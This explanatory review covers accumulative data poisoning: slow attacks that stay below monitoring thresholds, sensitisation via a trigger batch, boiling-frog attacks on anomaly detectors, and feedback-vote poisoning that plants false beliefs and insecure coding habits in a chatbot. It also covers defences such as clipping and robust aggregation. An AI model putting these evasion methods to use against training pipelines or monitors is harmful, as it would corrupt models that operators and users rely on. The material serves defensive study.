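# Accumulative data poisoning: how small poisons compound over training and how training dynamics reveal them

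## Training, poisoned data and who can tamper with it

Data poisoning is tampering with training data, or with the updates computed from it, to change what a machine-learning model learns. Early research mostly considered attackers who corrupt a dataset once, before training starts. The effect of accumulative poisoning instead builds up over many updates, each of which looks harmless on its own.

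An operator might retrain a spam filter every night on the messages users marked that day. Someone with a few dozen accounts could then mark a handful of loan adverts as "not spam" each day. Honest users disagree about adverts too, so an inspector checking any one day's votes would find nothing odd. Each night the filter shifts slightly, starting from where the previous night's training left it, and after some months the adverts may be reaching everybody's inbox.

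Attackers have tried cruder versions of this. The US standards agency NIST (2025) records in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that spammers sent millions of emails around 2016 to corrupt Gmail's spam classifier, and that users poisoned Microsoft's Twitter chatbot Tay within 24 hours of its release in 2016. Both systems kept learning after release. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested a gradual attack on data from a backbone network, using a detector that learned what normal traffic looked like from past traffic. The detector missed 4% of attacks when trained on clean data. An attacker who increased the traffic by about 5% each week for three weeks had a 50% chance of getting past it.

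Some feedback loops are now much shorter than a week. Cursor, which makes a code editor, uses the suggestions that programmers accept or reject to improve a completion model that handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that turns user reactions to Cursor's coding model, Composer, into a new version as often as every five hours. Cursor tests each new version and releases it if it finds no significant regression. This is a sensible guard against a sudden failure, but a loss too small to count as significant could pass the tests many times in a row unless somebody also compares the new version with a much older one.

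### How a model learns

A model is a function with adjustable numbers inside it, its parameters, written together as θ. The loss L(S; θ) measures how wrong the model is on a set of examples S. The gradient of the loss, ∇L, is a list with one slope per parameter, and each slope gives the change in the loss for a small change in that parameter. Training moves every parameter a little way against its slope. Computing the gradient on all the data at once is expensive, so each update uses a small group of examples, a batch. With S_t for the batch at step t, the update rule is

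θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(S_t; θ(t))

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Many training programs add momentum, a running total of past steps that fades at a rate μ:

v(t+1) = μv(t) − η∇L(S_t; θ(t)), and θ(t+1) = θ(t) + v(t+1)

With momentum, a batch continues to affect parameter updates for some steps after the model has seen it. An epoch is one pass through a dataset, and a checkpoint is a copy of the parameters saved during training.

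The rule evaluates the gradient at θ(t), the current parameters, and these depend on every batch that came before. So order matters, even if only slightly. Suppose a model starts at θ(0) and sees batch A, then batch B. Expanding the two updates gives

θ(2) ≈ θ(0) − η[∇L(A) + ∇L(B)] + η²H(B)∇L(A)

with all the derivatives taken at θ(0), and H(B) standing for the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on B. Swapping the batches leaves the bracket as it was but turns the last term into η²H(A)∇L(B). For a small learning rate the difference is tiny, but a training run contains thousands of such pairs.

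An attacker can damage a model by changing only the order of its training data. In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) left every training example clean and unaltered. Reordering whole batches cut an image classifier's accuracy on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, from 90.5% to about 78%. Moving individual examples between batches reduced image classifiers to near-random guessing. On a dataset of news articles, however, reordering whole batches had almost no effect. The attacker also needs access to the system that feeds data to the model, which is hard to get. Still, the usual theory of training assumes random sampling, and Shumailov and colleagues point out that operators rarely test or enforce it.

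### Three training settings

With a fixed dataset, the trainer collects all the data first, shuffles it and makes several passes over it. An outsider can plant examples but must do so in advance. Shafahi, Huang and Najibi (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, suggest leaving poisoned images on the web for a data-collection program to pick up. Their images carried correct labels, so checking the labels would not have exposed them. When the trainer was only adapting an existing network to a new task, a single poisoned image could control how the classifier behaved. When the network was trained from start to finish, the attack took about 50. Such an attacker doesn't know when the model will train on the poisoned examples or what state it will be in by then.

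Online learning removes part of that uncertainty because the model updates as data arrives, and the attacker can adjust new poison based on the results of earlier poison. *Data Poisoning Attacks against Online Learning* (Wang and Chaudhuri, 2018) treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker changes at most K examples in a stream of length T to do the most harm. Changing the example at time t alters every later version of the model, so the attacker gains by choosing which positions to change as well as what to put there. The attacker may aim to harm only the final model, which the paper calls the semi-online case, or to maximise the total harm over the whole stream, the fully-online case. The paper's learners were easier to attack when their learning rates shrank rapidly.

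Their attacker knows the entire stream, including future data, which no real attacker does. *An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) keeps the two names but restricts the fully-online attacker to data that has already arrived, and to positions fixed beforehand. An unknown future gives less protection than one might hope, at least in simple models. *Online Data Poisoning Attacks* (Zhang, Zhu and Lessard, 2019) treated the attack as a control problem and came close to the best possible attack without knowing the future data or the distribution behind it. In a linear-regression setting, *Attacks on Online Learners* (2023) likewise reports near-optimal results from a greedy strategy. It also reports that the accuracy of a basic handwritten-digit classifier dropped dramatically once the attack passed a critical strength. An operator who extrapolates from the mild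 effect of weak poison could therefore badly underestimate the damage from slightly stronger poison.

In continual learning, a related setting, whole tasks arrive one after another. *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) describes its attacker by the number of tasks poisoned and a cap on the average squared size of each perturbation. The attacker can shift the data steadily in one direction or make it noisier, within that cap. The steady shift is more relevant to accumulative poisoning.

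In federated learning, participants keep their data and send in updates. A server hands the current model to a selection of participants, or clients. Each computes an update G from its own data, and the server combines them:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η Σ G_n(t), summed over the clients n selected in that round

A dishonest client can poison its local data, or ignore the data and send the server any update it chooses. It also routinely receives the model's parameters. The server has little to inspect. *Accumulative Poisoning Attacks on Real-time Data* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) notes that a person can't check an update by eye, as they could a suspicious photograph, because it is only an array of numbers.

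The gradient depends on the model's current parameters, so an attacker who can see them can calculate what a batch will do before sending it. An attacker who can't see them can train a substitute model and hope it behaves similarly, which worked well enough for Shumailov and colleagues. NIST calls the first position white-box and the second black-box, with grey-box positions in between.

The weakest attacker in this literature is an ordinary chatbot user, who chooses prompts and votes on replies but cannot write the replies. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) simulated a user who prompts a model so that it sometimes produces a false statement, and upvotes the statement whenever it appears. These votes made up 10% of 2,000 feedback examples. After training, the model chose a false claim about an invented animal in 65% of multiple-choice trials, up from 5%, while its score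 on a general-knowledge test stayed about the same. When asked open questions about the animal, the model still gave its old answers. But when the votes favored an insecure coding habit, the habit appeared in 60% of open-ended coding answers.

### What the attacker wants

Some poisoning aims to make a model worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning and considers it usually detectable, since accuracy and similar measures fall. That judgement is reasonable when the operator has time to react, but a sudden fall, or a gradual one over many weeks, is harder to deal with.

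Targeted poisoning changes the output on only a few chosen inputs. The poisoned frog images of Shafahi and colleagues and the votes about the invented animal are both examples. Such a change barely affects an average over thousands of test questions, so a steady benchmark score is poor evidence that a model has not been poisoned.

A backdoor makes a model behave badly when its input contains a particular pattern, called the backdoor trigger, such as a small patch on an image or an odd phrase in a prompt. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally. The attacker has to put the trigger into the training data and later present it to the finished model.

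Adversarial examples are inputs altered, often imperceptibly, to fool a trained model. They are not poisoning, because they leave the model's parameters unchanged. Retraining on clean data does not protect against them, because they do not result from tampering with the training.

A trigger batch is easy to confuse with a backdoor trigger. In the attack of Pang and colleagues, a series of inconspicuous updates makes the model sensitive to a particular later batch of training data, called the trigger batch. A single training update on that batch then makes the model's accuracy collapse for every user. Even clean data can cause the collapse once the earlier updates have prepared the model. A backdoor trigger, by contrast, is part of an input and works each time somebody includes it.

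That attack also shows why a poison rate, the share of examples, tokens or updates that is poisoned, means little unless the reader knows what total it is measured against. In one calculation, Pang and colleagues poison every example for two epochs, so the rate within each batch is 100%. But the model first trained for 40 epochs on trusted data, its burn-in phase, so only about 4.8% of all the examples it has processed are poisoned.

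### What a detector's numbers mean

A poison detector's usefulness depends on three rates. The detection rate is the share of poisoned samples it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean samples it flags. The base rate, which people tend to forget, is the share of all samples that are poisoned.

Suppose a detector catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a dataset of one million samples, 100 of them poisoned, it would flag 95 poisoned samples and about 10,000 clean ones, so fewer than 1% of its flags would be correct. Catching all the poison would add only five correct flags and wouldn't reduce the number of false ones. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 1% to roughly 0.01%.

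The general formula comes from Bayes' theorem. With base rate b, detection rate d and false-positive rate f,

share of flags that are right = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f)

When the base rate b is tiny, the false-positive rate f largely determines what share of alarms are real. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that detects computer break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even if the software caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would make a third of the alarms false. At one in 1,000, only about 2% of alarms would be real, and he expected people to ignore them.

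The harm from false flags depends on how the trainer responds to them. If the trainer drops flagged samples, the detector in the example removes about 1% of the clean data, which may be acceptable if the dropped samples are not the rare ones that the model most needs. If the trainer has a person investigate each flag, or bans the contributor, 10,000 false flags are far too many.

The same arithmetic applies to whole updates. Pang's burn-in phase alone had 20,000 updates, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1% of clean updates would raise about 200 false alarms during it. The operator can loosen the threshold to reduce false alarms, but a looser threshold also lets a slow attacker do more without being flagged.

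## How small biases add up over many updates

Defenders need a stricter definition of accumulation than the example of the spam filter that shifts a little every night provides. Let τ be the smallest damage that an operator would notice. Poisoning is accumulative if each poisoned update would do less damage than τ on its own in an otherwise clean training run, but all of them together do more.

### Four ways for poison to accumulate

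In drift, every poisoned update moves the model slightly in the same direction, and the total effect is roughly the sum of these small moves. The nightly votes on loan adverts are an example. Shuffling the votes would change little, and removing a tenth of them would remove about a tenth of the effect.

In sensitisation, an inconspicuous accumulative phase makes the model vulnerable to a later trigger batch, as in the attack of Pang and colleagues. The order is essential because the trigger batch would do much less damage if it came first.

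Dose is the number of times a model trains on examples of one association, such as a name paired with a false claim. A few repetitions may have no effect on the model's answers, and a few more may be enough for it to learn the association. As with drift, the order of the examples usually matters little. But a repeated example changes the model less once the model has learned it, because the loss on that example approaches zero and so does the gradient. An attacker who relies on drift therefore has to keep supplying data that goes slightly further in the intended direction than the model has already moved.

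Feedback occurs when the changed model alters the data it receives next. For example, a video site's recommender that starts to favour one kind of video will collect more clicks on those videos and then train on those clicks. An experimenter can test for feedback by repeating the run with the original poison but with the later data that a clean model would have received. Any damage that disappears in the repeated run came through feedback.

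A single huge batch that ruins a healthy model is poisoning but not accumulative poisoning, because its damage alone exceeds τ. If a batch would have been harmless without weeks of preparation, the attack is sensitisation, even if the collapse looks sudden.

Natural drift in the data also adds up over many updates, without any poisoning. Spammers change their wording and network traffic grows, so a model that retrains on recent data should change too. The resulting sequence of updates may look just like a slow attack. To tell the two apart, an operator usually needs information from outside the data stream, such as who sent the data or whether a trusted sample shows the same trend.

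Honest labelling errors can also accumulate if they are consistent. Mistakes in both directions partly cancel, but a team that always marks invoices as spam will push the filter as steadily as an attacker would. An alarm would still be useful in this case, but the operator should respond by retraining the labellers instead of banning them.

### Why a small bias outgrows the noise

Drift builds up over many updates because random errors cancel and a constant bias does not. Each batch contains different examples, so each update moves the model along a given direction in parameter space by a random amount, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. An attacker adds a constant push b to every update.

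If the random movements are independent, their variances add. After T steps the variance of the total is Tσ², so its standard deviation is σ√T. The attacker's pushes simply sum to bT. The bias, measured in standard deviations of the accumulated noise, is therefore

bT / (σ√T) = (b/σ)√T

With σ = 1 and b = 0.05 this gives:

| Step | Accumulated noise (σ√T) | Accumulated bias (bT) | Bias divided by noise |
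|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| 3,600 | 60 | 180 | 3 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 500 | 5 |

A shift of a twentieth of a standard deviation is undetectable in a single update, but if every update repeats it, the total by step 10,000 is far outside what chance would produce. Training runs of that length are not unusual. The burn-in phase alone in Pang and colleagues' experiments lasted 20,000 steps.

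The accumulated bias reaches k standard deviations of the accumulated noise at step (kσ/b)², so an attacker who halves the bias per step has to wait four times as long. This assumes that the noise is independent across steps. When a trainer makes complete passes over a shuffled dataset, the noise partly cancels within each pass, so the bias stands out sooner. In a live stream, neighbouring batches tend to resemble each other, so the noise grows faster and the bias takes longer to stand out.

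Defenders can also add up updates to detect a small bias. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) keep a running sum of the gradients from each machine that contributes to training. They remove a machine when its sum strays too far from the majority's, with a limit that grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps summed. A constant bias should eventually exceed this limit, while honest noise should stay within it. In *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021) prove that defences that judge each round separately can leave an error that further training never removes.

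A small, steady push is much easier to detect if you know its direction. Suppose a model has a million parameters, each with independent noise of σ = 1. The noise in a single update has a total length of about 1,000, and a push of 0.05 barely changes it. A monitor that tracks the accumulated change along the attacker's direction reaches a signal of one standard deviation at step 400, while one that tracks only the total length of that change needs about 570,000 steps.

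### The pull of clean data

So far nothing has resisted the attacker. In practice most training data is clean, and it tends to push the model back. Let x be the model's distance from its best position along one direction, and suppose the clean loss near that position is ½hx². The number h is the curvature, which measures how steeply the loss rises as the model moves away. The clean gradient is then hx. If poison adds a constant bias b to the gradient, pointing away from the best position, the update becomes

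x(t+1) = (1 − ηh)x(t) + ηb

Starting from x = 0, the solution is x(t) = (b/h)[1 − (1 − ηh)^t]. The model moves away from 0 until the pull of the clean data balances the push at x = b/h. It covers about 63% of that distance in the first 1/(ηh) steps. The learning rate η affects how fast the model gets there but not where it stops.

With η = 0.01 and b = 0.05, the limit in a steep direction with h = 1 is 0.05, and the model gets most of the way there in about 100 steps. In a flat direction with h = 0.01, the limit is 5, a hundred times further, and the same progress takes about 10,000 steps. At step 100 the model has moved 0.03 in the steep direction and 0.05 in the flat one. By step 10,000 the distances are 0.05 and about 3.2, so a short test would reveal little of the later difference.

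The pull also limits the random movement caused by gradient noise. If the noise has standard deviation σ = 1, this movement settles at a standard deviation of about σ√(η/2h), which is 0.07 in the steep direction and 0.7 in the flat one. The final bias is therefore about 0.7 standard deviations in the steep direction and 7 in the flat one. The effect of each push fades after roughly 1/(ηh) steps, so only pushes within about that many steps of each other can add up.

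The effect of poison fades where clean data constrains the model tightly and clean training continues after the poison stops. In the example, the remaining displacement halves every 69 steps in the steep direction and about every 6,900 in the flat one. Poison compounds where clean data constrains the model only weakly and the attacker can keep adding more. Rare subjects are an obvious case. In the experiment by Hillel and colleagues, the votes were about an invented animal, so no honest examples existed to correct the model. Stopping training soon after the last poisoned update also leaves the model little time to recover.

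This analysis assumes that the curvature stays fixed. That is reasonable for small movements along one direction, but it would poorly describe sensitisation, where early updates change how the model responds to a later batch.

### The boiling frog attack

In *ANTIDOTE*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) named their slow attack after the folk tale that one can boil a frog by warming the water gradually. The attack targeted a traffic monitor for Abilene, a US research backbone network. The monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data varies most. Four directions captured most of the variation in the network's traffic. The monitor treated movement along them as normal and raised an alarm when too much of the traffic lay outside them.

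The attacker wants to flood one route with traffic in a denial-of-service attack without setting off the alarm. Beforehand, it adds junk traffic, which the paper calls chaff, to the same route, mostly when traffic is already heavy. The chaff increases the variance along that route. When PCA retrains, its "normal" directions turn towards the route, so the flood looks more like ordinary variation.

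One week of chaff that raised average traffic on the affected links by 10% increased the share of missed floods from 3.67% to 28%. Reaching 50% took a rise of about 18%. In the boiling frog version, the monitor retrained every week and the attacker added more chaff each time. As in the group's 2008 paper, growth of 5% a week reached 50% after three weeks, while growth of 15% a week took the share above 70%. Three rises of 5% compound to about 16%, so the slow attack needed almost as large a rise as the one-week attack, and its main advantage was that traffic changed little from one week to the next.

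Before each retraining, the monitor discarded any time interval it had flagged as abnormal, but this filter became less effective as the attack continued. Under the 15% schedule, it discarded a relatively large share of the chaff at first, but after about a month that share had fallen to around 5%, the same as under the slower schedules. The chaff that got through shifted the monitor so that it flagged less of the later chaff, and more then entered the next round of training.

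Rubinstein and colleagues simulated the traffic for the multi-week test, using a model fitted to one week of real data. The real six-month record changed so much that PCA often performed poorly from one week to the next even without poison. Nelson (2010) argues in *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* that steady traffic is the ideal case for this detector, so its failure in the simulation suggests that it could also fail in realistic conditions. This argument seems fair, though an operator with such an erratic detector might have stopped relying on it before any attack.

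The defence, also called ANTIDOTE, replaces variance with a measure of spread based on medians, which a few extreme values cannot change much. It sets the alarm threshold in a similar way. In Nelson's tests with growth of 1% or 2% a week, the new detector missed fewer than 20% of floods after ten weeks, whereas the original missed more than half at 2%. Under the faster schedules, the share of missed floods rose for several weeks and then fell. As the chaff grew, the detector discarded more of it before retraining, so the feedback now worked against the attacker.

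Some other retrained detectors also seem to resist slow poisoning. In *Can't Boil This Frog*, Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) argue this for autoencoder-based detectors in industrial control systems. Autoencoders are neural networks that learn to reproduce their input.

### How far an attacker can move an average

The PCA experiments show that a slow attack can succeed, but they don't establish a limit on its effect. *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (Kloft and Laskov, 2010) studies a detector simple enough to analyse exactly. The detector stores the average of its past data, called the centre, and accepts any new point within a distance r of it. Each accepted point then shifts the centre slightly. The attacker can add points but can't alter anyone else's, and wants the detector to accept a malicious point that is currently too far from the centre.

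The attacker does best by placing each new point exactly on the boundary, in the direction of the malicious point. Each new point shifts the centre and the boundary slightly that way, so the next one can lie slightly further out. Let D be the distance the centre has moved, in units of r, after i attack points against a detector that started with n points.

Suppose a detector starts with n points and an attacker adds i more, moving its centre by a distance of D radii. If the detector keeps all its past data, then D ≤ ln(1 + i/n). Each new point carries less weight than the one before, so the attack slows. If the detector keeps a fixed window of n points and drops an old one for each new one, then D = i/n and the attack never slows. With n = 1,000, moving the centre by one radius takes at least 1,718 attack points against the full memory and 1,000 against the window. Moving it by five radii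 takes at least 147,000 against the full memory but 5,000 against the window.

Full memory is therefore much safer, but it stops the detector from following honest changes in the data, which is usually the reason for updating it. Kloft and Laskov looked for a safer way to discard points. One rule they tried was to drop the stored point nearest to the new one, to keep the stored data varied. In their simulations the attacker still made linear progress, and with high-dimensional data moved the centre even faster than against the simple window. They also tested the rule on real web requests, with a window of 250 points and attacks from 20 classes. The attacker never needed to add more than 35% as many points as the window held.

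These results assume that every new point comes from the attacker. Honest traffic changes the picture because it pulls the centre back. If the attacker supplies a share ν of the new points, the expected displacement follows

E(D_{i+1}) = (1 − (1 − ν)/n) E(D_i) + ν/n

This equation has the same form as the curvature equation, with (1 − ν)/n in place of ηh and ν/n in place of ηb. The displacement settles at ν/(1 − ν) radii, however long the attack lasts. On average, an attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by at most about 0.05 of a radius, one with 20% by a quarter of a radius, and one with 50% by a full radius. This limit protects better than full memory, under which the centre keeps moving outward indefinitely.

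The calculation relies on the detector accepting all honest points. Once the boundary has moved far enough, some honest points fall outside it and stop pulling the centre back, and the attack speeds up. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a cap α on the rate of false alarms. If the rate exceeds the cap, the operator restores a safe copy of the detector and pauses its learning. The limit on the expected displacement becomes

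(ν + α(1 − ν)) / ((1 − ν)(1 − α))

For an attacker with 5% of the traffic and a false-alarm cap of 1%, this is about 0.06 of a radius instead of 0.05.

An operator can easily monitor the false-alarm rate, but limiting an attacker's share of the data is harder when anyone can open more accounts. The bound also describes an average displacement and assumes that honest data stays centred where it began. Even a small displacement is enough to let in a malicious point that starts just outside the boundary.

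### Poisoning as a control problem

For a detector that stores an average, geometry gives the attacker's best move. Most learners are too complicated for that. Zhang and colleagues instead describe the attacker as somebody steering a system, much as an engineer would steer a chemical plant. At each step the attacker sees the current model θ_t and the next honest data point z_t, and hands the learner an altered point a_t. The aim is to minimise the expected value of

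Σ γ^t [λ g_nef(θ_t) + g_per(z_t, a_t)]

Here g_per is the penalty for altering the data point, and g_nef measures how far the model is from what the attacker wants. For example, g_nef could be the distance to a target model or the loss on examples of a planted backdoor. The weight λ balances the two terms. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much the attacker cares about later steps.

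The attacker doesn't know the future data, so it estimates the data distribution from what it has seen and simulates a plausible continuation. It plans several alterations ahead, carries out only the first, observes the new model and plans again. Engineers call this model predictive control. Zhang and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to train an attack policy that works without knowing the formula for the learner's updates.

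In this framework, a slow attack is the attacker's best plan under certain penalties. Suppose the attacker wants a total push of B. If the penalty is proportional to the size of each alteration, as in the paper's own example, splitting B into T equal parts leaves the total penalty unchanged. If the penalty grows with the square of the size, splitting reduces the total from B² to B²/T. An alarm that reacts only to large changes has a similar effect, because it penalizes one big push more than many small ones. Guarding only against sudden changes therefore gives a competent attacker a reason to go slowly.

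Clean data pulls the model back after a poisoned push, so the timing of the push matters. A push made k steps before the end of training keeps a fraction (1 − ηh)^k of its effect. In the earlier example, a push made 1,000 steps before the end keeps almost none of its effect in the steep direction and about 90% in the flat one. An attacker who cares only about the final model, the semi-online case of Wang and Chaudhuri, should therefore push late in steep directions but loses little by starting early in flat ones. An attacker who wants to harm every version along the way has more reason to start early in both.

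Zhang and colleagues also bound how much an attacker loses by not knowing the data distribution. If the attacker's estimate differs from the truth by ε, the cost of its plan exceeds that of the best possible plan by at most γC_max ε/(1 − γ)², where C_max is the largest cost a single step can incur. When the data comes from a finite set, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of points observed, so watching the stream for four times as long halves it. But raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99, which makes the attacker more patient, multiplies the bound by 110. The guarantee is therefore weakest for the patient attackers who would rely on accumulation. The bound is a worst case, though, and an actual attack may come much closer to the optimum.

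## Poisoning that leaves accuracy intact until one batch breaks the model

The curvature analysis explains little about sensitisation, the mechanism behind the attack that Pang and colleagues designed against models that keep training on live data. They assume an operator who monitors accuracy and halts training when it declines. A gradual decline would give the operator time to react, so the attacker keeps accuracy nearly level through hundreds of updates and then does most of the damage in a single update on a trigger batch. They measure success by the single-step drop, the percentage points of accuracy that the model loses in that update.

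### Two gradients and the angle between them

Let V be a validation set, a sample of clean data that stands in for the inputs the model will meet in use. If the model trains on a batch S, a first-order expansion gives the new validation loss:

L(V; θ − η∇L(S; θ)) ≈ L(V; θ) − η ∇L(V; θ) · ∇L(S; θ)

The dot is the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients entry by entry and sums the results. It is positive when the gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they oppose each other. In a healthy model, the gradient on a clean batch roughly aligns with the gradient on V because both come from the same kind of data, so training on the batch lowers the validation loss. When the inner product is negative, the update raises the validation loss.

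In a model with only two parameters, each gradient is an arrow in a plane. These made-up arrows, with η = 0.1, show what the attacker is after:

| Situation | Validation gradient | Batch gradient | Inner product | Predicted change in validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy model, clean batch | (2, 1) | (3, 1) | 7 | −0.7 |
| Healthy model, poisoned batch | (2, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 | +0.1 |
| Sensitised model, clean batch | (2, −4) | (−1, 5) | −22 | +2.2 |

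An ordinary attacker tampers with the batch, which changes only the batch gradient. Pang and colleagues' attacker also moves the model beforehand, which changes both gradients, because both depend on the current parameters. The healthy and the sensitised model can receive the same images in the clean batch. In the earlier two-batch expansion, the small term η²H(B)∇L(A) described how training on A alters the effect of B. The accumulative phase adds up many such alterations in a direction the attacker chooses.

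Written as an optimisation problem, the attacker's aim is to

minimise ∇L(V; A(θ)) · ∇L(P(S); A(θ)), subject to L(V; A(θ)) ≤ L(V; θ) + γ

Here A(θ) is the parameters after the accumulative phase, and P(S) is the trigger batch after any tampering. The cap γ is the largest rise in validation loss that the attacker expects the operator to tolerate. An ordinary attacker faces the same problem with θ fixed and can choose only P.

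The attacker can respect the cap because the parameters can move to a point where the loss is the same but its slope is much steeper. Each quiet batch is therefore designed to produce a gradient that resembles that of the clean batch it replaces, which keeps accuracy up, while also pushing the parameters towards a lower inner product. Much of what the model learns in this phase is genuine, so its accuracy reveals little about the attack.

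The expansion omits terms of order η², so it is reliable only for small changes. An attacker can use it to choose which way to push, but not to predict the size of a collapse.

### The 54-point drop

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes. The 40-epoch burn-in phase brought test accuracy to 83.38%, and an accumulative phase of 1,000 updates lowered it only to 82.09%. One update on a clean trigger batch of 100 images then lowered it to 27.66%, a drop of about 54 points. When an ordinary attacker instead used one update on a poisoned batch straight after burn-in, accuracy fell from 83.38% to 72.07%, a drop of about 11 points.

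This result comes from the simulation of federated learning, in which the attacker alters the gradients directly instead of finding images that would produce them. The paper's introduction omits this when it gives the figures, so a reader could easily think they came from poisoned images.

The comparison also depends on gradient clipping, which the trainer applied in both runs to any gradient with a norm above 10. Without clipping, an ordinary attacker could scale up one poisoned gradient until accuracy fell to 10.18%, about the same as guessing among ten classes. The accumulative phase is therefore most useful to an attacker who can't send a huge update.

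The damage grew with the number of quiet updates before the trigger batch. In a separate test by Pang and colleagues, a clean trigger batch left accuracy at 84% after 50 quiet updates, 78% after 100, 63% after 200 and 42% after 500. When the attacker also poisoned the trigger batch, accuracy fell to 34% after 200 quiet updates.

More clean training beforehand helped only against a weak attack, which left accuracy at 34% in the model given 40 epochs of clean training and at 80% in one given 100. At the strength used in the main run, the model with 100 epochs ended at 25%. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 200 accumulative poisoning updates followed by a trigger batch left a classifier at 22%. The paper discusses the MNIST test alongside the altered-gradient experiments but also gives a pixel limit for it, so it is unclear what the attacker was allowed to alter.

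### When the attacker can only alter images

In the simulation of online learning, the attacker had to submit images and could change each pixel by at most 3%, 6% or 10% of the full brightness range, changes a person would hardly notice. A poisoned trigger batch on its own lowered the model's accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. After an accumulative phase, the trigger batch lowered it by about 3 to 12 points in a single step.

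In the most damaging run, accuracy fell from 81.34% to 69.35%. The attack in that run also changed the momentum setting in the trainer's program, which someone who only supplies images could not do. Without that change, the largest drop was still 11 points. Pang and colleagues got similar results after replacing the network's batch normalisation layers, which rescale its internal signals using statistics from the whole batch. The attack therefore does not seem to rely on those layers.

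In most of these runs the attacker poisoned every image in each quiet batch. When the attacker could poison only 10% of them, the accuracy drop shrank from 6.7 to 2.2 points with a fixed trigger batch, and from 12.0 to 6.2 points with a trigger batch that the attacker kept improving during the accumulative phase. An operator would notice a loss of 6 points in one step, but would still have a working model.

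The gap between the two simulations makes sense because a CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, while ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters. Most possible gradients therefore correspond to no image, let alone one that closely resembles a real photograph. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier, 2024) compared altered gradients with poisoned images, using an attacker who recalculated the poison at every update. Altered gradients that made up 1% of each batch reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier to guessing. At the same rate, poisoned images with no limits on their appearance made training diverge in three of four runs, and the attack weakened further when the images had to stay close to real ones. This attack has no initial phase that leaves accuracy intact, but the comparison supports treating the 54-point and 12-point drops as results for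 two different attackers.

### What the 4.76% counts

Pang and colleagues calculate the overall poison rate, as a share of all examples processed, like this:

(rate within each batch × accumulative epochs) / (burn-in epochs + accumulative epochs) = 100% × 2 / (40 + 2) ≈ 4.76%

Somebody who inspected only the quiet batches would find nothing but poison.

The overall rate falls when the trusted training lasts longer, even if the attacker does the same work. After 100 burn-in epochs, two poisoned epochs would amount to only 1.96%. The rate also doesn't measure how many different examples the attacker needs. A thousand batches of 100 cover CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images twice, so in this calculation the attacker tampers with every image.

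In a fixed, shuffled dataset with the same 4.76% poison rate, each batch of 100 would contain about five poisoned images and 95 clean ones. The attacker in the calculation instead controls 1,000 whole batches in a row, with no clean data between them to counteract the poison.

### Gradient clipping

Gradient clipping shortens any gradient longer than a limit c without changing its direction. Many trainers already use it to keep training stable. With clipping, one update without momentum can move the parameters by at most ηc, where η is the learning rate.

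The inner product depends on the lengths of both gradients and the angle between them, but clipping limits only the length of the batch gradient. In the two-parameter example, clipping to a length of 1 reduces the damage to the sensitised model from 2.2 to 0.43 and the ordinary attack's damage from 0.1 to 0.07, so the damage to the sensitised model is still about six times as large. Clipping also slows learning from clean data, reducing the benefit of a clean batch to the healthy model from 0.7 to 0.22.

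Pang and colleagues' experiments with altered gradients show a similar pattern. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracy after the trigger batch, with an accumulative phase of 1,000 updates where there was one:

| Length limit | Ordinary attack, most damaging setting | Accumulative attack, headline setting | Accumulative attack, most damaging setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.18% | 21.73% | 11.17% |
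| 10 | 70.16% | 27.66% | 21.17% |
| 1 | 83.14% | 69.54% | 61.87% |
| 0.1 | 83.66% | 80.98% | 76.55% |

A limit of 1 makes the ordinary attack almost harmless, but under the accumulative attack the model keeps most of its accuracy only when the limit is tightened to 0.1. The accumulative attack's most damaging setting is somewhat less stealthy, because it puts more weight on sensitising the model to the trigger batch and less on preserving accuracy before that batch arrives.

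In federated learning, an attacker's influence depends heavily on when the server clips. If the server clips only the combined update, a dishonest client that can predict the honest contributions can send one large enough to cancel and replace them. Clipping each client's contribution before adding them up limits the attacker, whose influence then grows only with the number of clients it controls.

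Tighter clipping also slowed the rise in test accuracy when Pang and colleagues trained a classifier from scratch. Clipping may do less harm once a model is mature. In *Exploring Model Dynamics for Accumulative Poisoning Discovery*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2023) took a CIFAR-10 model with 86.3% accuracy and trained it on 100 more clean batches. Its accuracy ended at 86.2% with clipping and 84.4% without. An operator could therefore clip loosely during burn-in and tighten the limit when untrusted data starts to arrive, although the model would then adapt more slowly to real changes in the data.

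Clipping also judges each update separately. It restricts how far one update can go but not where 1,000 permitted updates lead together.

### Four anomaly detectors

Pang and colleagues also ran four anomaly detectors on the doctored images. All four examine features, the internal values that a network computes from an image:

- Kernel density measures how close an image's features lie to stored examples that the model classified correctly.
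- Local intrinsic dimensionality uses the distances to an image's nearest neighbours to estimate in how many directions the surrounding data varies.
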